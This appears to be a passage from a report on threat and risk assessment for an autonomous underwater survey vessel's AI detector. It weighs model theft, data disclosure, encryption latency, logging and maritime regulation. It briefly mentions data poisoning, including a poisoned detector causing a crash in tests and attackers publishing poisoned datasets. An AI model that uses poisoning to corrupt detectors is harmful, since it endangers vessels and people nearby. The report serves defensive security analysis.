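To compare the failures, the analyst could multiply the yearly chance of each by its cost. In this invented example, the chance that a stranger recovers the vessel in a given year is 0.2% when the support ship stays close. It rises to 5% on longer missions without a support ship, because the vessel may drift ashore or end up in a fishing net. In both cases, a stranger who recovers the vessel copies its unencrypted memory half the time.

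| Failure | Cost | Chance with support ship | Expected yearly cost | Chance without | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | €40,000 | 25% | €10,000 | 25% | €10,000 |
| Missed deadline | €200,000 | 3% | €6,000 | 3% | €6,000 |
| IP theft | €2,000,000 | 0.1% | €2,000 | 2.5% | €50,000 |
| Data disclosure | €1,000,000 | 0.1% | €1,000 | 2.5% | €25,000 |

With the same AI and the same attackers, removing the support ship moves theft and disclosure from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Theft overtakes misclassification once the chance that a stranger recovers the vessel exceeds 1% a year. If the maker sells the same vessel openly, a rival can buy one. Recovery at sea then adds little to the risk of theft, but it still exposes the images.

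Analysts usually rate injuries on a separate scale because expected cost is a poor measure of danger to people. A collision that kills a diver should not rank below the theft of a model just because the collision is rare.

Suppose the owner encrypts the memory, and a stranger who recovers the vessel can copy the contents only 5% of the time. On missions without a support ship, the expected cost of theft falls to €5,000 and that of disclosure to €2,500. But if the chip has to decrypt the model for every image, and this takes 0.3 seconds, the detector answers in 0.8 seconds instead of 0.5. That still meets the two-second deadline in clear water but misses the 0.67-second deadline in silt. If this doubles the chance of a collision, the expected cost of missed deadlines rises to €12,000 a year, making them the largest risk.

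The total still falls from €91,000 to €29,500, so the encryption is worth having. The owner could avoid most of the delay by decrypting the model only at startup, but this would protect it less well. The owner could also slow the vessel from 1.5 to 1.2 metres a second. If the stopping distance shrinks with the square of the speed, the vessel would then have about 2.6 seconds to react in silt, but the survey would take 25% longer.

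Logs create a similar conflict. An investigator would want every image, but 30 days of uncompressed video at 768 by 384 pixels and 30 frames a second takes up about 70 terabytes, and a thief could read all of it if it is unencrypted. Saving one frame a second takes 2.3 terabytes. Storing only the model's labels, scores and times takes very little space and reveals less, but an investigator couldn't tell from them whether a label was right.

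### How far to trust the ratings

Many published ratings are expert judgements. Nies and colleagues say that theirs are subjective. Bitton and colleagues used a more formal procedure, in which eight experts compared attributes of attacks in pairs, for instance by saying which of two kinds of access is harder to get and by how much. Comparing all 11 kinds of access would take 55 questions, so the method groups attributes and compares only those in the same group.

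The method also checks whether each expert's answers are consistent. If $a_{ij}$ is how many times harder access $i$ is to get than access $j$, perfectly consistent answers satisfy

$$a_{ik}=a_{ij}\,a_{jk}$$

If an expert rates the model file as three times as hard to reach as the training data, and the training data as three times as hard to reach as the scene, they should rate the model file as nine times as hard to reach as the scene. Experts whose answers strayed too far from this kind of consistency had to revise them.

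The agreement among the experts was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. With eight experts, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.71 between two experts' rankings, which is high. But the experts could agree and still be wrong, because people who have read the same papers may share the same mistakes. Nobody has compared their scores with a record of real attacks.

Some of the scores would also be wrong for a vessel. The experts rated access to the deployed model file as the hardest to get, which makes sense for a company's server but not for a device that anyone can buy and open. They rated denial of service as less severe than tampering or disclosure, but a delay of a few seconds that would annoy a website's users may cause a vessel to hit something. Poisoning also scored low because the attacker needs write access to the training set. But a poisoned detector caused the crash in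 the Plymouth tests, and an attacker without that access can sometimes publish a poisoned data set and wait for a developer to download it.

The assumptions about attackers' skill may also be out of date. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported rapid progress in AI systems' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the ratings from 2021 and 2024 predate that report. Such systems probably help most with network intrusions, which depend largely on skill and time, and much less with catching a vessel or holding a probe against its chip.

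An analyst can test how much this matters by changing the assumption. Suppose an intruder has a 0.1% chance each year of copying both the model and the images from the support ship, and the theft would cost €3 million. The expected annual cost is €3,000. If AI tools make such an intrusion ten times as likely, it rises to €30,000 and exceeds every other risk in the first scenario. A ranking that changes this easily should not decide the whole security budget. Bolbot and colleagues include uncertainty in their risk matrix, so the owner can at least see which ratings are little more than guesses.

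### What the rules require

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled surface ships. Maritime Commons' *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), from the US Coast Guard, confirms that the code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary measure. It covers cargo ships under SOLAS, the main international convention on ship safety. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, which would take effect on 1 January 2032. In December 2026, a committee is due to set up a working group on how to gather experience with the voluntary code.

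The text appears in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). It recommends a risk assessment that includes the remote operations centre and covers cyber incidents and software failures as well as fire and damaged components. The assessment should consider events that affect several systems at once, which partly answers the objection to FMEA. The code does not prescribe a method but refers to STPA and several others. After any software change, which would include retraining a detector, owners should also review the description of how the ship operates.

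Ships should have predefined fallback states that do not create an intolerable risk, and operators should have ample time to take over. Logs should record automated decisions in enough detail to reconstruct them, and owners should keep the logs for at least 30 days. These logs provide evidence that would otherwise be missing after the four failures. Theft and disclosure get less attention. The stated purpose of the risk assessment is to protect people on board, the environment and the ship's safety, so it largely excludes the theft of a model when the ship is unaffected, apart from a general recommendation to prevent unauthorised access.

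Mandatory rules already exist for ordinary cyber risks. The IMO required shipping companies to include these risks in their safety management by 2021. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members certify ships, has requirements for the ship as a whole (E26) and for the systems aboard (E27). Bolbot and colleagues report that both are mandatory for classed ships and offshore installations contracted for construction after 1 July 2024, and that neither prescribes a method of risk assessment.

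None of this gives the cable vessel's owner much guidance. The IMO code is for surface ships, and Nies and colleagues found no cybersecurity requirements for uncrewed underwater vehicles in the standards they reviewed in 2024. For now, a threat analysis of such a vessel will probably depend on whether a customer or insurer wants one.
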